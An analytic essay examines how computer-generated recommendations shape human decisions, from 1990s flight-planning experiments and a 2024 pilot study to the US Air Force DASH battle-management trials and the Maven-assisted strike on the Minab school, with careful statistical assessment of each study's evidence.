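A gap of the same size in the other direction is equally likely, so the two-sided probability from Fisher's exact test is about 0.30. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05. Combining the two groups given computed routes, in which seven of 20 pilots chose the eastern route, and comparing them with the sketchers, of whom one in ten did, gives 0.21. With one sketcher choosing the eastern route, seven of the ten pilots who were given a route without asking would have had to choose it for the probability to fall below 0.05.

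The size of the effect is therefore almost unknown. The best estimate is that an unrequested proposal raised the share of pilots choosing the poor route by 30 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 60 points. If the true shares were 10% and 40%, an experiment would need more than 30 pilots in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

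The researchers' summaries make stronger claims than this. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same 30 pilots, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor route, a comparison of four pilots with one. The 1994 article concludes that a design induced 40% of the pilots to select a poor plan, but one sketcher in ten selected it without any proposal.

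The evidence for the other findings is stronger. In the first case, 18 of the 20 pilots with computed routes took the computer's path, compared with only two of the ten sketchers. A difference that large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The difference in the second case is also statistically significant, though narrowly. So the experiment establishes that a computed route changes what pilots choose and how much they explore. It is plausible that it also leads more of them to choose a bad plan, and the pilots' spoken reasoning shows how this could happen, but the third case alone does not prove it.

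### Dispatchers, and the trouble with a human safety valve

The same research group repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan routes from the ground. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes this second experiment, which examined, among other things, when computed routes influence dispatchers, for better or worse, and how well dispatchers recognise that a flight needs a new plan.

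Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both the pilots and the dispatchers in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that a computer's suggestion can significantly affect people's decisions if it arrives early in their own work on the problem. It influences both how they assess the situation and how they evaluate the alternatives.

Brittleness is harder to deal with when a program's proposal affects how a person assesses the situation. The usual safeguard against situations the designers did not foresee is to leave the final decision to a person, whom Smith and colleagues describe as the typical "safety valve". This works only if the person notices that the program cannot handle the situation. But if the proposal has already shaped her view, she may miss the feature that the program left out.

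The Testbed had a simple defect of this kind, in that it could not represent uncertainty in a forecast. The pilots all knew that forecasts are uncertain, so a general reminder would have told them nothing new. They needed something to make them apply that knowledge to a particular gap between two storms on a particular afternoon.

Layton and colleagues reject "avoid excessive automation" as too simple a rule, since one sketcher found the poor route without help and others wasted fuel. They suggest that the computer should work out the best route of each class, such as one north of the storm and one south, and leave the person to compare them. Someone choosing between two routes must look at the weather around both. The researchers also caution that people may fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

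Some commercial software now works roughly like this. Skywise (2026) advertises a flight-planning release that computes several complete routes at once and lists them in a table that dispatchers can sort by attributes such as fuel burn and distance. This should make it harder to accept a route by default. But a table of fuel and distance would not have helped in the third case, because the problem with the eastern route was a risk the program did not calculate.

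Another program, Flyways, uses AI trained on past flights and dispatchers' decisions. According to Aerospace America, it often presents routes dispatchers might not otherwise have considered, which would have helped the sketchers in the second case. When dispatchers reject a suggestion, the program prompts them for a reason and learns from the answer. This helps improve the program, but if dispatchers have to explain only their rejections, accepting a suggestion becomes easier than rejecting it. The pilots who took the eastern route needed to be asked about the route they were accepting.

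### Software that criticises a plan

A more radical change is to let the person plan first and have the computer comment. A general introduction from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, calls such programs critiquing systems, or critics. A critic takes the problem and the user's partial or finished solution and returns a critique. It can work with limited knowledge because it doesn't have to produce a whole solution itself. Critics suit open-ended work that nobody can fully program, and users who don't want to give up the decision.

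In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) tested a critic in medical laboratories. Before a transfusion, technologists have to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that could react against the donor's. One group solved four such cases with the critic, and another solved them without decision support. The group with the critic had a much lower misdiagnosis rate (p < 0.000005). Few researchers had evaluated critics by then.

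The result is strong, but the study only compared a critic with no help. It shows that a critic can prevent mistakes, but leaves open whether a program that proposed the answer would have prevented more of them, or how well either would work when its knowledge is wrong.

The storm cases suggest how a critic might do on flight plans. It would probably have done well in the second case, since it could have warned the sketchers about the headwinds they had failed to look up. Criticism alone would not have been enough for the pilot who flew around the entire storm system, because he needed somebody to show him a better route.

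The third case is harder, because a critic is as likely to fail as any other program when its designers have left something out. Suppose the critic treated the forecast as certain, as the Testbed did. If a pilot sketched the western route, the critic would warn him about moderate turbulence, which led several pilots to abandon that route. If he then tried the eastern route, the critic would raise no objection. A pilot who took this as approval could end up in the same gap between the same two storms, though he would at least have begun with a plan of his own and might defend it.

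Layton and colleagues suggested an alerting function that would avoid part of this problem. It would warn pilots when a route came too close to a developing storm, whether the pilot or the computer drew it, or would stop the computer from proposing such a route. To build it, the designers must know that developing storms are a weakness of their program. In the Testbed they did know, because they had chosen the case for that reason.

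### A newer test with pilots

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, ran an experiment that nearly repeats the third case, and they name the 1997 work as the closest to their own. They put 32 professional pilots from four German airlines in a flight simulator and gave them emergencies in which they had to choose another airport. All of them had a table of nearby airports with weather, runways and fuel. Eight had only this table. Another eight also got recommendations for up to three airports once the emergency had begun. A third group got no recommendations, but throughout the flight the table highlighted possible problems at each airport in yellow and red. The last group had highlights during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

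The system's "AI" scored airports with a weighted sum of many criteria, which the researchers had tuned by hand. The experiment tested how pilots would react to the system's advice, and they could not easily see why it ranked one airport above another, so the use of a hand-tuned formula matters less than it may seem.

In the scenario with a flawed recommendation, a power cut had closed Hamburg, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Hanover was a poor choice because every other flight bound for Hamburg would be heading there too, and the system ignored traffic. The experimenters had told the pilots beforehand that the system used only the information in the table. If a pilot asked or thought about traffic, they told him that Hanover was filling up.

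| Pilots out of eight | Table only | Recommendations | Highlights | Highlights, then recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Avoided it because of traffic | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Avoided it for other reasons only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The difference between one pilot and six is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02 one-sided, 0.04 two-sided). The figures for the two other versions do not differ reliably from the first group's. The bottom row shows that the group with only the table was partly lucky, since two of its pilots avoided Hanover by choosing Berlin because it was closer, without considering traffic. The two pilots who did not follow the bad recommendation were among only three in their group who had set the system's suggestions aside and thought for themselves.

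This result partly makes up for the small groups in the 1994 experiment. In each experiment, one group received a poor recommendation it had not asked for, and another used a similar tool that did not give one. Across both experiments, two of 18 pilots made the poor choice without the recommendation and ten of 18 with it. A test that keeps the two experiments separate gives a p-value of about 0.01. The tasks differed too much for the combined percentages to mean much, but the claim that a bad proposal leads experienced pilots into a bad plan looks much better supported than it did on the 1994 data alone.

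The highlights unexpectedly drew pilots' attention to a harmless condition. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. Pilots who had only the table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or did not mention it. Many who saw it in red found it hard to ignore, even while saying that it did not matter, and one said it had made him look at Hanover. The turbulence display had a similar effect on how pilots judged the western route in 1994. A designer who removes the recommendation but keeps the warnings can still push people towards one option by marking a small fault in another.

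After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those with only the table, but pilots given recommendations were no faster than those given highlights. In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots who had highlights first and then a recommendation were 82 seconds faster than those with a recommendation alone, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Many of those who had highlights first had already picked an airport during normal flight in case of an emergency, and they used the recommendation to confirm it. Pilots who saw the same recommendation with less preparation had to stop and check it.

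This kind of preparation was the closest the experiment came to giving pilots a plan of their own before the computer offered one, but they could not always use it. In the Hamburg case, most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. Instead, they had an hour of flying left and needed an airport close to their destination, so they had to start again, this time with the computer's list in front of them.

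## US Air Force experiments with computer-generated battle plans

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which battle managers tried out planning programs. The programs were prototypes, unlike the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that US forces already use in operations. Some of them produced about 300 options for a single problem, whereas the pilots who found Hamburg closed had at most three recommended airports to check.

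### What a battle manager plans

Battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. They receive tasks through a chat log and a headset, often several at once, and must find forces that can do each one. They weigh dozens of factors, including the target, the friendly aircraft available, the weather and the risk to civilians. Some tasks need several aircraft and weapons together, and finding them all by hand is slow. Capt. Steven Mohan, who took part in the second experiment, describes one such task in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. It needs one weapon on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link.

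A course of action arranges such a combination into a sequence of steps that serves the commander's aims. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account of the third experiment, quotes an example from Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series. A bomber can approach its target from several directions, and each approach has its own risks and needs its own support, such as tankers, surveillance, cyber operations or attacks on air defences. The planner has to decide the route, the support and the timing together.

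The Air Force divides this work into 52 decisions, and each experiment in 2025 tested software for one part of it. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, battle managers first fought a simulated battle with their usual tools. Programmers then spent two weeks writing software and testing it with the battle managers in similar scenarios. Because the run without the new software came first, some of the later improvement may come from practice, though practice could hardly explain the gains in speed.

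### Faster recommendations, with subtle mistakes

In April 2025, DASH 1 brought together US and Canadian battle managers, four company teams and one team of Air Force programmers. The software had to work out which actions towards something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that people using the software made decisions seven times faster on average. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone and generated three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate.

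For DASH 2, in July, six company teams and one Air Force team wrote software that matched weapons to targets. When a task arrived, the software gave the battle manager a ranked list of suitable forces, often with reasons. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software answered in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people working without it. Two of the companies' programs each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. She writes that their accuracy was "on par with human performance".

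Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a Space Force officer who works with Ohlund's team, was more guarded in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in about 16 minutes, but some of its plans had subtle mistakes and would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that assigns a weapon with an infrared sensor without accounting for cloud.

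Both statements can be true, since people also make plans that don't work. But at the same error rate, producing more plans means producing more faulty ones. One company's program gave valid recommendations about 70% of the time, and Henley reports that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. If a program like that produced 300 options for a problem, about 90 would be faulty before the change and nearly 30 might be faulty after it. People who wrote three plans with a 30% error rate would have about one faulty plan to find, and they would at least know what they had considered while writing it.

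Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the experiments, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force had not given the software any weather data. He said a person would consider the weather automatically. That is probably true of someone making a plan but less certain of someone checking one, since airline pilots searched less widely once a computer had proposed a route.

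### The best program against people in general

DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with six company teams, one Air Force team and battle managers from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. This time the software had to generate whole courses of action. The problems included an ordinary airstrike, a strange electromagnetic signal to investigate and a disabled, drifting Navy ship to protect.

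According to Henley's account of the third experiment, the Air Force judged 97% of the best system's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. People typically took about 19 minutes and the software less than one. The organisers also saw no hallucinations, the incorrect or irrelevant output that language models sometimes produce.

This compares the best program with people in general. Henley gives no scores for the other six programs, and the top score in a group tends to overstate that program's ability. Suppose seven programs were equally good, each with an 80% chance of producing a viable plan, and judges scored 30 plans from each. The top program would score about 89% on average through luck alone. A 9-point gain from luck would not explain a 49-point gap. The winner also had a real advantage. Ohlund explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI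 tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that its developers had put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for the program.

Ohlund acknowledged that the human planners had several disadvantages. Most had trained for air operations, but the organisers gave them an hour of problems that also involved other domains, and deliberately put them under stress. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. They and the software had the same 20 or so pages of briefing documents, which the software retained in full but the planners often forgot or misremembered under pressure.

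That is a good reason to use software, and battle managers would also face unfamiliar problems in a real war. So the 48% is informative, but it doesn't measure how well they do the work they trained for.

The simulation again could not fully represent weather, so people introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97% is therefore weak evidence that the software would have avoided the infrared mistake from DASH 2. The Air Force also ran the experiment, judged the plans and published the result, and Henley doesn't say how many plans there were or what counted as viable. The best program probably did beat these people on these problems, but an outsider cannot tell how large its advantage would be elsewhere. Ohlund himself said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards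 a plan that forces can execute.

How well people can check the software's plans is a harder question for oversight. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs sensors on something, he thinks first of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. A space system might do the job without putting a crew in danger. He saw the software's purpose as suggesting forces he would not have thought of, but said he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. The software would therefore help him most with the options he is least able to check, and checking them is close to the task Bainbridge called impossible.

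### Three hundred options for one problem

Even an expert in every service's systems could not read everything the DASH 2 programs produced. Over 6,000 solutions to 20 problems is about

6,000 ÷ 20 = 300 options per problem.

A person who spends 30 seconds on each option needs two and a half hours to read the 300 options for one problem. Reading all 6,000 options, which the program produced in one hour, would take 50 hours. A battle manager who has to settle 20 problems in an hour has three minutes for each, enough to read six options, or 2% of the 300.

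Thirty seconds is only a guess, and many of the 300 may be near-copies that a reader could dismiss at a glance. But even at five seconds each, reading the list would take 25 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes people needed to write three plans of their own.

Something must therefore rank the options or cut them down. Ohlund said the programs ranked their recommendations by the evolving situation and the commander's intent, which is broad guidance on what the operation should achieve. Somebody has to turn that guidance into a rule a program can apply, and the rule determines which six options the battle manager reads.

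Mucheberger's choice between an aircraft and a space system can illustrate this, with invented scores. Suppose the aircraft gets 9 out of 10 for the quality of its information and 3 for the safety of the crew, while the space system gets 6 and 10. If the rule gives information a weight of *w* and safety the remaining 1 − *w*, the totals are

aircraft: 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*

space system: 6*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10 − 4*w*.

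The two are equal at *w* = 0.7, so a small change in the weight reverses their order. With a weight of 0.75, the aircraft leads 7.5 to 7.0, and with 0.65 the space system leads 7.4 to 6.9. Few commanders could say which of these two weights they meant. With only two options this would do little harm, because the battle manager would see both. In a list of 300, a similar change can move an option from the top six to a part of the list that nobody reads.

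In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund distinguishes between two roles for humans. A human in the loop helps create the decision, while a human on the loop receives recommendations that the computer has already sorted, prioritised and sequenced, and makes "some final decisions". By this definition, a battle manager who reads the top six of 300 is on the loop, even if no weapon can be released without his approval.

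The organisers can reasonably reply that nobody needs to read every option. Ohlund argues that software can explore many courses of action while forces execute only a few, which keeps options open as the situation develops. If the enemy moves an air defence battery and blocks the bomber's first approach, a second is ready. This is an advantage over a team with three plans, which might have to start again.

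Keeping spare plans has two limits. Someone still has to check the second plan when the first one fails, probably with less time than before. Spare plans also protect against a fault only if they don't share it. If each option independently had a 30% chance of being faulty, the chance that all six on a shortlist were faulty would be 0.3⁶, or less than one in a thousand. But a program that doesn't account for the weather can put an infrared weapon into all six, and then a single bank of cloud makes them all fail. A shortlist of different kinds of plan, like the one Layton and colleagues suggested for flight routes, would be safer than the six highest-scoring plans.

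### Plans as a starting point

Some participants described a more modest use for the software. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, a battle manager in DASH 3, had doubted that it could help with such difficult and nuanced work. She found that some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions", imperfect but good enough to build on, and she came to trust it more.

On this account the battle manager still does some planning, which should keep her more engaged with the problem than approving a finished plan would. However, she has to notice which 20% is missing, and most of the people who planned events with incomplete AI-written advice did not notice what it left out. Growing trust is a benefit only if the software is reliable, and Henley does not compare the participants' trust with the accuracy of the plans they saw.

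### The 2026 experiments and the missing measurements

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three kinds of software in an experiment called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how the first program recommends actions against a target, the second ranks the forces best suited to each action, and the third adds the support that each ranked pairing needs. Different companies wrote the programs, so a battle manager who uses the final output depends on several teams' choices about what to prioritize. If each program had a 90% chance of keeping the best option available, that option would remain after all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

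Capt. Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that one task used to take his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the software they could finish five or six in the same time, or about one every ten minutes. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was continuing and that the first trends resembled the earlier results. He wants battle managers to present the right commander with the best possible "menu of decisions". The commander would then choose from options that a battle manager had picked from the software's selection.

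The Air Force ran another DASH experiment in July 2026. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Elizabeth Frost of the Air Force Research Laboratory says the experiment demonstrated that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's cognitive resources. Henley gives no figures for this effect or for how many plans were viable.

None of these accounts, from 2025 or 2026, reports how often battle managers caught a faulty plan. Participants in MASH looked for weaknesses in the software's reasoning and reported them to its developers, but a list of the faults they found does not show how many they missed. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a study of people working with a program that recommends plans, uses a suitable measure: how often people correctly chose the other plan when the program's first recommendation was wrong.

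The closest laboratory evidence comes from a much simpler task. Parasuraman, de Visser and colleagues (2012), in *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias*, gave 100 young adults ten seconds to pick the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and the friendly unit that should engage it. They were right 83% of the time on their own and 89% of the time with an aid that was right 80% of the time, so people and aid together did better than either alone.

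They still did worse when the advice was wrong. With an aid that was always right, people scored 94%. If they did equally well whenever the imperfect aid was right, the averages imply that they scored roughly 69% when it was wrong, compared with 83% unaided. These people knew the exact rules for a correct answer and could call up the relevant distances with one click, whereas a battle manager has no such quick way to check a consideration that the software left out.

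*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that an aid that is right less than about 70 to 75% of the time can leave people worse off than no aid. The DASH 2 program whose recommendations were 70% valid was at the edge of that range. The threshold may not apply to battle planning, especially on problems where people alone manage only 48%, but it is a reason to test each program with its users before relying on it.

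The accounts also do not include any measurement of planning skill, and two weeks would be too short to show its loss. The Air Force could test the battle managers' oversight by inserting plans with known faults into the lists and counting how many the managers reject. To test for loss of skill, it would have to bring regular users of the software back months later and ask them to plan without it. The enlisted airman with two years' training would be especially useful to follow, because he may never have to learn to build such plans by hand.

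## The Maven targeting system and the Minab school strike

US targeting staff used the Maven Smart System to prepare the opening strikes of the US and Israeli war against Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. US records still listed the building as part of a naval base, and several groups of people had reviewed the target. Most public information about the planning comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

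### What Maven does for a targeting staff

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, describes two main parts of the Pentagon's Project Maven. The first is computer vision, for which contractors trained algorithms on drone video and satellite images to pick out people and vehicles in new footage. The second is the Maven Smart System, which combines drone, radar and satellite feeds with written reports in a single display. Google was the Pentagon's first technology partner but left in 2018 after protests about its role in AI targeting, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over.

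The Smart System merges intelligence feeds for targeting staff, lists and ranks possible targets, and suggests which aircraft or weapon could strike each one. The same program therefore filters the information planners see and generates their options, while commanders still make the final decision on what to strike and when.

Palantir's Maven also runs other companies' software. In the Iran war, it used Anthropic's language model Claude as an extra layer of reasoning and Anduril's Lattice to combine sensor data. Reports differ on how much Claude did. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both accounts may describe the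 same work, since an analyst can turn a point of interest into a target, but the Pentagon has not said how often that happened. The Israeli military also uses Maven, according to five people cited in a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Commanders credit AI with large gains in speed. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by the Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, collects their claims. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Adm. Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, head of the Air Force's special operations command, said threat intelligence now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

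The faster warnings are the more convincing gain. An aircraft flying at 800 km/h covers more than 260 km in 20 minutes and less than 1 km in three seconds, so a crew that used to hear about a missile launcher after passing it can now avoid it. A false warning usually leads only to a detour. The number of targets struck is harder to interpret because it measures how much the forces did, not how accurately they chose and hit targets.

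### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building was once inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. Amnesty International analysed satellite imagery and found that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports this finding and puts the school less than 100 yards from the naval installation. Just Security lists other changes from the same years: the watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The school also had an online presence for years.

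In 2019 a US intelligence analyst reviewing possible targets in Iran noticed that the site had changed and wrote a remark about it in a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* reports that the remark never reached commanders. Over the following years, analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database.

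That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on people typing in changes. The US Government Accountability Office wrote in 2020 that MIDB could not meet current needs. The Pentagon is replacing it with a more automated system called MARS, but the project is years behind schedule. MIDB also holds the national no-strike lists, so a correct entry could have both removed the school from the targets and put it on a no-strike list.

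Preparations for the war then left little time for corrections. Talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, and staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg reporting. Analysts first updated the records of targets that were mobile or more threatening than the fixed naval site. The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the site's old label to Centcom, where officers reportedly used it to produce coordinates without checking it against current images.

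Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders then reviewed the target. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry say confidence in its label as a military site stayed high throughout. On the morning of 28 February, while classes were under way, at least two missiles hit the school and its surroundings.

Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026) counted at least 157 dead, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Drop Site News, whose reporter Jeremy Scahill described the investigation in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives a total of at least 168 dead, so some reports may have confused the total with the number of children.

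### An inquiry that the Pentagon has not published

The United States at first denied striking the area, and President Trump blamed Iran without evidence. A preliminary Pentagon investigation then found that the United States was responsible. By June, the official position was only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on an IRGC base.

Cooper ordered a fuller inquiry and appointed an Air Force general from outside Centcom to lead it. The general's team submitted its work in April, and Centcom was still reviewing it months later. AP (2026) reported in July that no final public account had appeared more than 120 days after the strike. The report was still unpublished in mid-October, when The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that senior officials meant to hold it until after the elections at the earliest. Draft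 defence bills in both houses of Congress would force its release.

The delay also affected people inside the military. CNN's sources, in a report carried by KEYT, said that the routine review that would normally follow such a strike at once had not begun by early July. They also said Centcom had given only a handful of officers access to the inquiry's interviews, although commanders still striking Iran could have learned from them. Targeting staff who never find out what an earlier review missed lack the kind of feedback that may have helped people in Shaw and Nave's experiment resist wrong advice.

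### An old record in a fast campaign

The outdated record is the best supported of the reported causes. All the detailed reconstructions include it, and the building would probably not have reached the target list if somebody had corrected it. The outdated record is not a fault of AI, since a planner reading a printout of the same database would have seen the same wrong label. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that view from its own sources and called the early speculation about AI wrong.

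The Pentagon knew that its targeting records went out of date. In the mid-2010s, some of its data for places such as Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old, and intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update it by hand. In 2017 they began updating several thousand outdated records on North Korea, and it took more than a year to finish the critical ones.

An old database leads to more mistaken strikes when forces strike faster. Suppose that one record in 1,000 labels a civilian building as military, and that nobody catches any of these mistakes. A campaign against 100 targets then has about a 10% chance of hitting such a building, while a campaign against 13,000 would hit about 13 on average. This can happen even if the software makes no errors of its own. A staff with 100 targets also has more time to check each one, so the real difference could be larger.

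### Alerts, and too few people to act on them

In July 2026, three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had shown warnings about old records. According to Aydogan's (2026) summary of the report, commanders who wanted to move quickly set these warnings aside. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the sources believed this decision contributed directly to the strike.

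If the sources are right, the platform correctly flagged a problem and the commanders overrode it. This part of the failure would then be neither an omission error nor a case of trusting a machine too much.

The alerts may not have been very informative, however. Much of the intelligence behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old, so a large share of the target list probably carried a warning. Commanders may already have known that the records were old. "It was obviously old info", one source told CNN. An old label on a naval base is usually still correct, so a commander could not tell from the alerts which of several hundred old records was wrong.

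A full update would have taken months at the pace of the North Korean effort. A much quicker check might have been enough in Minab, where commercial images showed the sports field and separate entrances. At 15 minutes each, comparing 1,000 targets with a recent image and a public map would take 250 hours of work.

This makes the cuts to Centcom's civilian-protection staff more important. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered reductions in these teams, and Centcom's shrank from ten people to one. Ten people could do 250 hours of checking in about three long days, while one person would need more than six weeks of ordinary working time.

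There is good evidence that the team was cut, and nobody on it reviewed the Minab site, so the cut removed a chance to catch the mistake. A full team might still have missed it. Its members would have had to look at the site itself, not only at the same database entry, and commanders who set aside the platform's alerts might also have overruled a colleague.

### What staff expected of Maven

In September, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry had also found that some Centcom personnel relied heavily on Maven and expected it to identify outdated or conflicting intelligence. Outlook India attributes the same account to the Washington Post. Maven did not flag the school, and the staff who relied on it to do so had less reason to check for themselves. This is an omission error, like those in Skitka's flight task.

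Palantir responded that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* likewise reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or decided by itself to attack the school.

Palantir may well be right about this, but its answer doesn't refute the inquiry's finding. The staff apparently misunderstood what the program checked. If they thought it compared old labels with new evidence when it only displayed and ranked what the database contained, it could work as designed and still leave a school on the list. Whoever trained the staff and set the procedures was responsible for making that limit clear. Since the Minab strike, Palantir has built tools for Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence and look for information that could disqualify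 a target, so it was able to build the check that staff were counting on.

The CNN and Bloomberg reports are hard to reconcile, because if the screen showed warnings about old data, it would be odd for anyone to rely on Maven to find it. Perhaps commanders dismissed the warnings while more junior staff assumed the software would catch anything serious. The alerts may also have measured only a record's age, whereas staff expected Maven to detect contradictions. Aydogan does not identify the platform with the alerts as Maven, so the reports may describe two different programs. The sources are anonymous, and some may prefer to blame commanders and others the software. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, over-reliance on Maven remains a plausible contributing cause, but the public evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the outdated record.

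Lost skill, at least, does not seem to be the explanation. The analyst in 2019 saw that the site had changed, which was the judgement the military needed, but the information then stayed in the wrong tool.

### Five reviews of one mistake

The number of people who reviewed the target makes the failure look more surprising than it was. Suppose that each of the five groups, from the intelligence staff to the commanders, had an even chance of noticing that the site was a school. If they all checked independently, the chance that all five would miss it is

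0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, or about 3%.

If the other four simply accept the intelligence staff's classification, the chance is 50%. Lawyers asked whether an attack on a naval base is lawful will correctly say that it is. Their approval may reassure the commander, although it adds no evidence that the place is a naval base.

The imagery specialists' mistake is harder to explain. Officials told the New York Times that the images in use were seven years old, so they would date from about 2019. But Zee News reports that images from 2018 already showed a football pitch, brightly painted walls and play markings. If both reports are correct, even the outdated images should have shown signs of a school. The specialists may have had poorer images, or only a minute to look. They may also have been checking only that the building was where the database placed it, which takes much less attention than working out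 what it was for. Pilots in the 1994 flight-planning experiment made a similar mistake when they looked at a storm map to confirm a computed route.

US targeting doctrine provides for a more demanding but optional review, called target vetting, in which officials look at new images and at any disagreements about what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that skipping it before the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". According to the same report, Centcom did vet targets before the war. The important questions are whether the vetting covered the school and whether anyone searched beyond the official database, where the 2019 remark would have been.

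Some targeting experts want software to make this search. An automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps could flag a target for a person to examine, and the Pentagon has announced a similar AI project. Such a comparison would probably have flagged the Minab school, which had an online presence. A warning that a public map shows a school at the site is also much harder to dismiss than a notice that a record is old. However, staff could easily come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a building is military, even though some schools are on no map.

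### Somalia before and after Maven

A single strike cannot show whether Maven makes mistakes more or less common. Airwars tried to answer that question with older data. The US military introduced the computer-vision software at a base in Somalia in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In November 2026, Shabibi compared the strikes that Airwars had recorded in Somalia in the two years before Maven's introduction with those in the two years after it. He published the analysis jointly in The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

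| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were many more strikes. If the rate had stayed at 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. About 35 of the 54 additional deaths therefore correspond to the larger number of strikes, and 19 to the higher rate of deaths per strike.

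The higher rate could also be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in four. A few very deadly strikes could also raise deaths per strike without any general change in accuracy.

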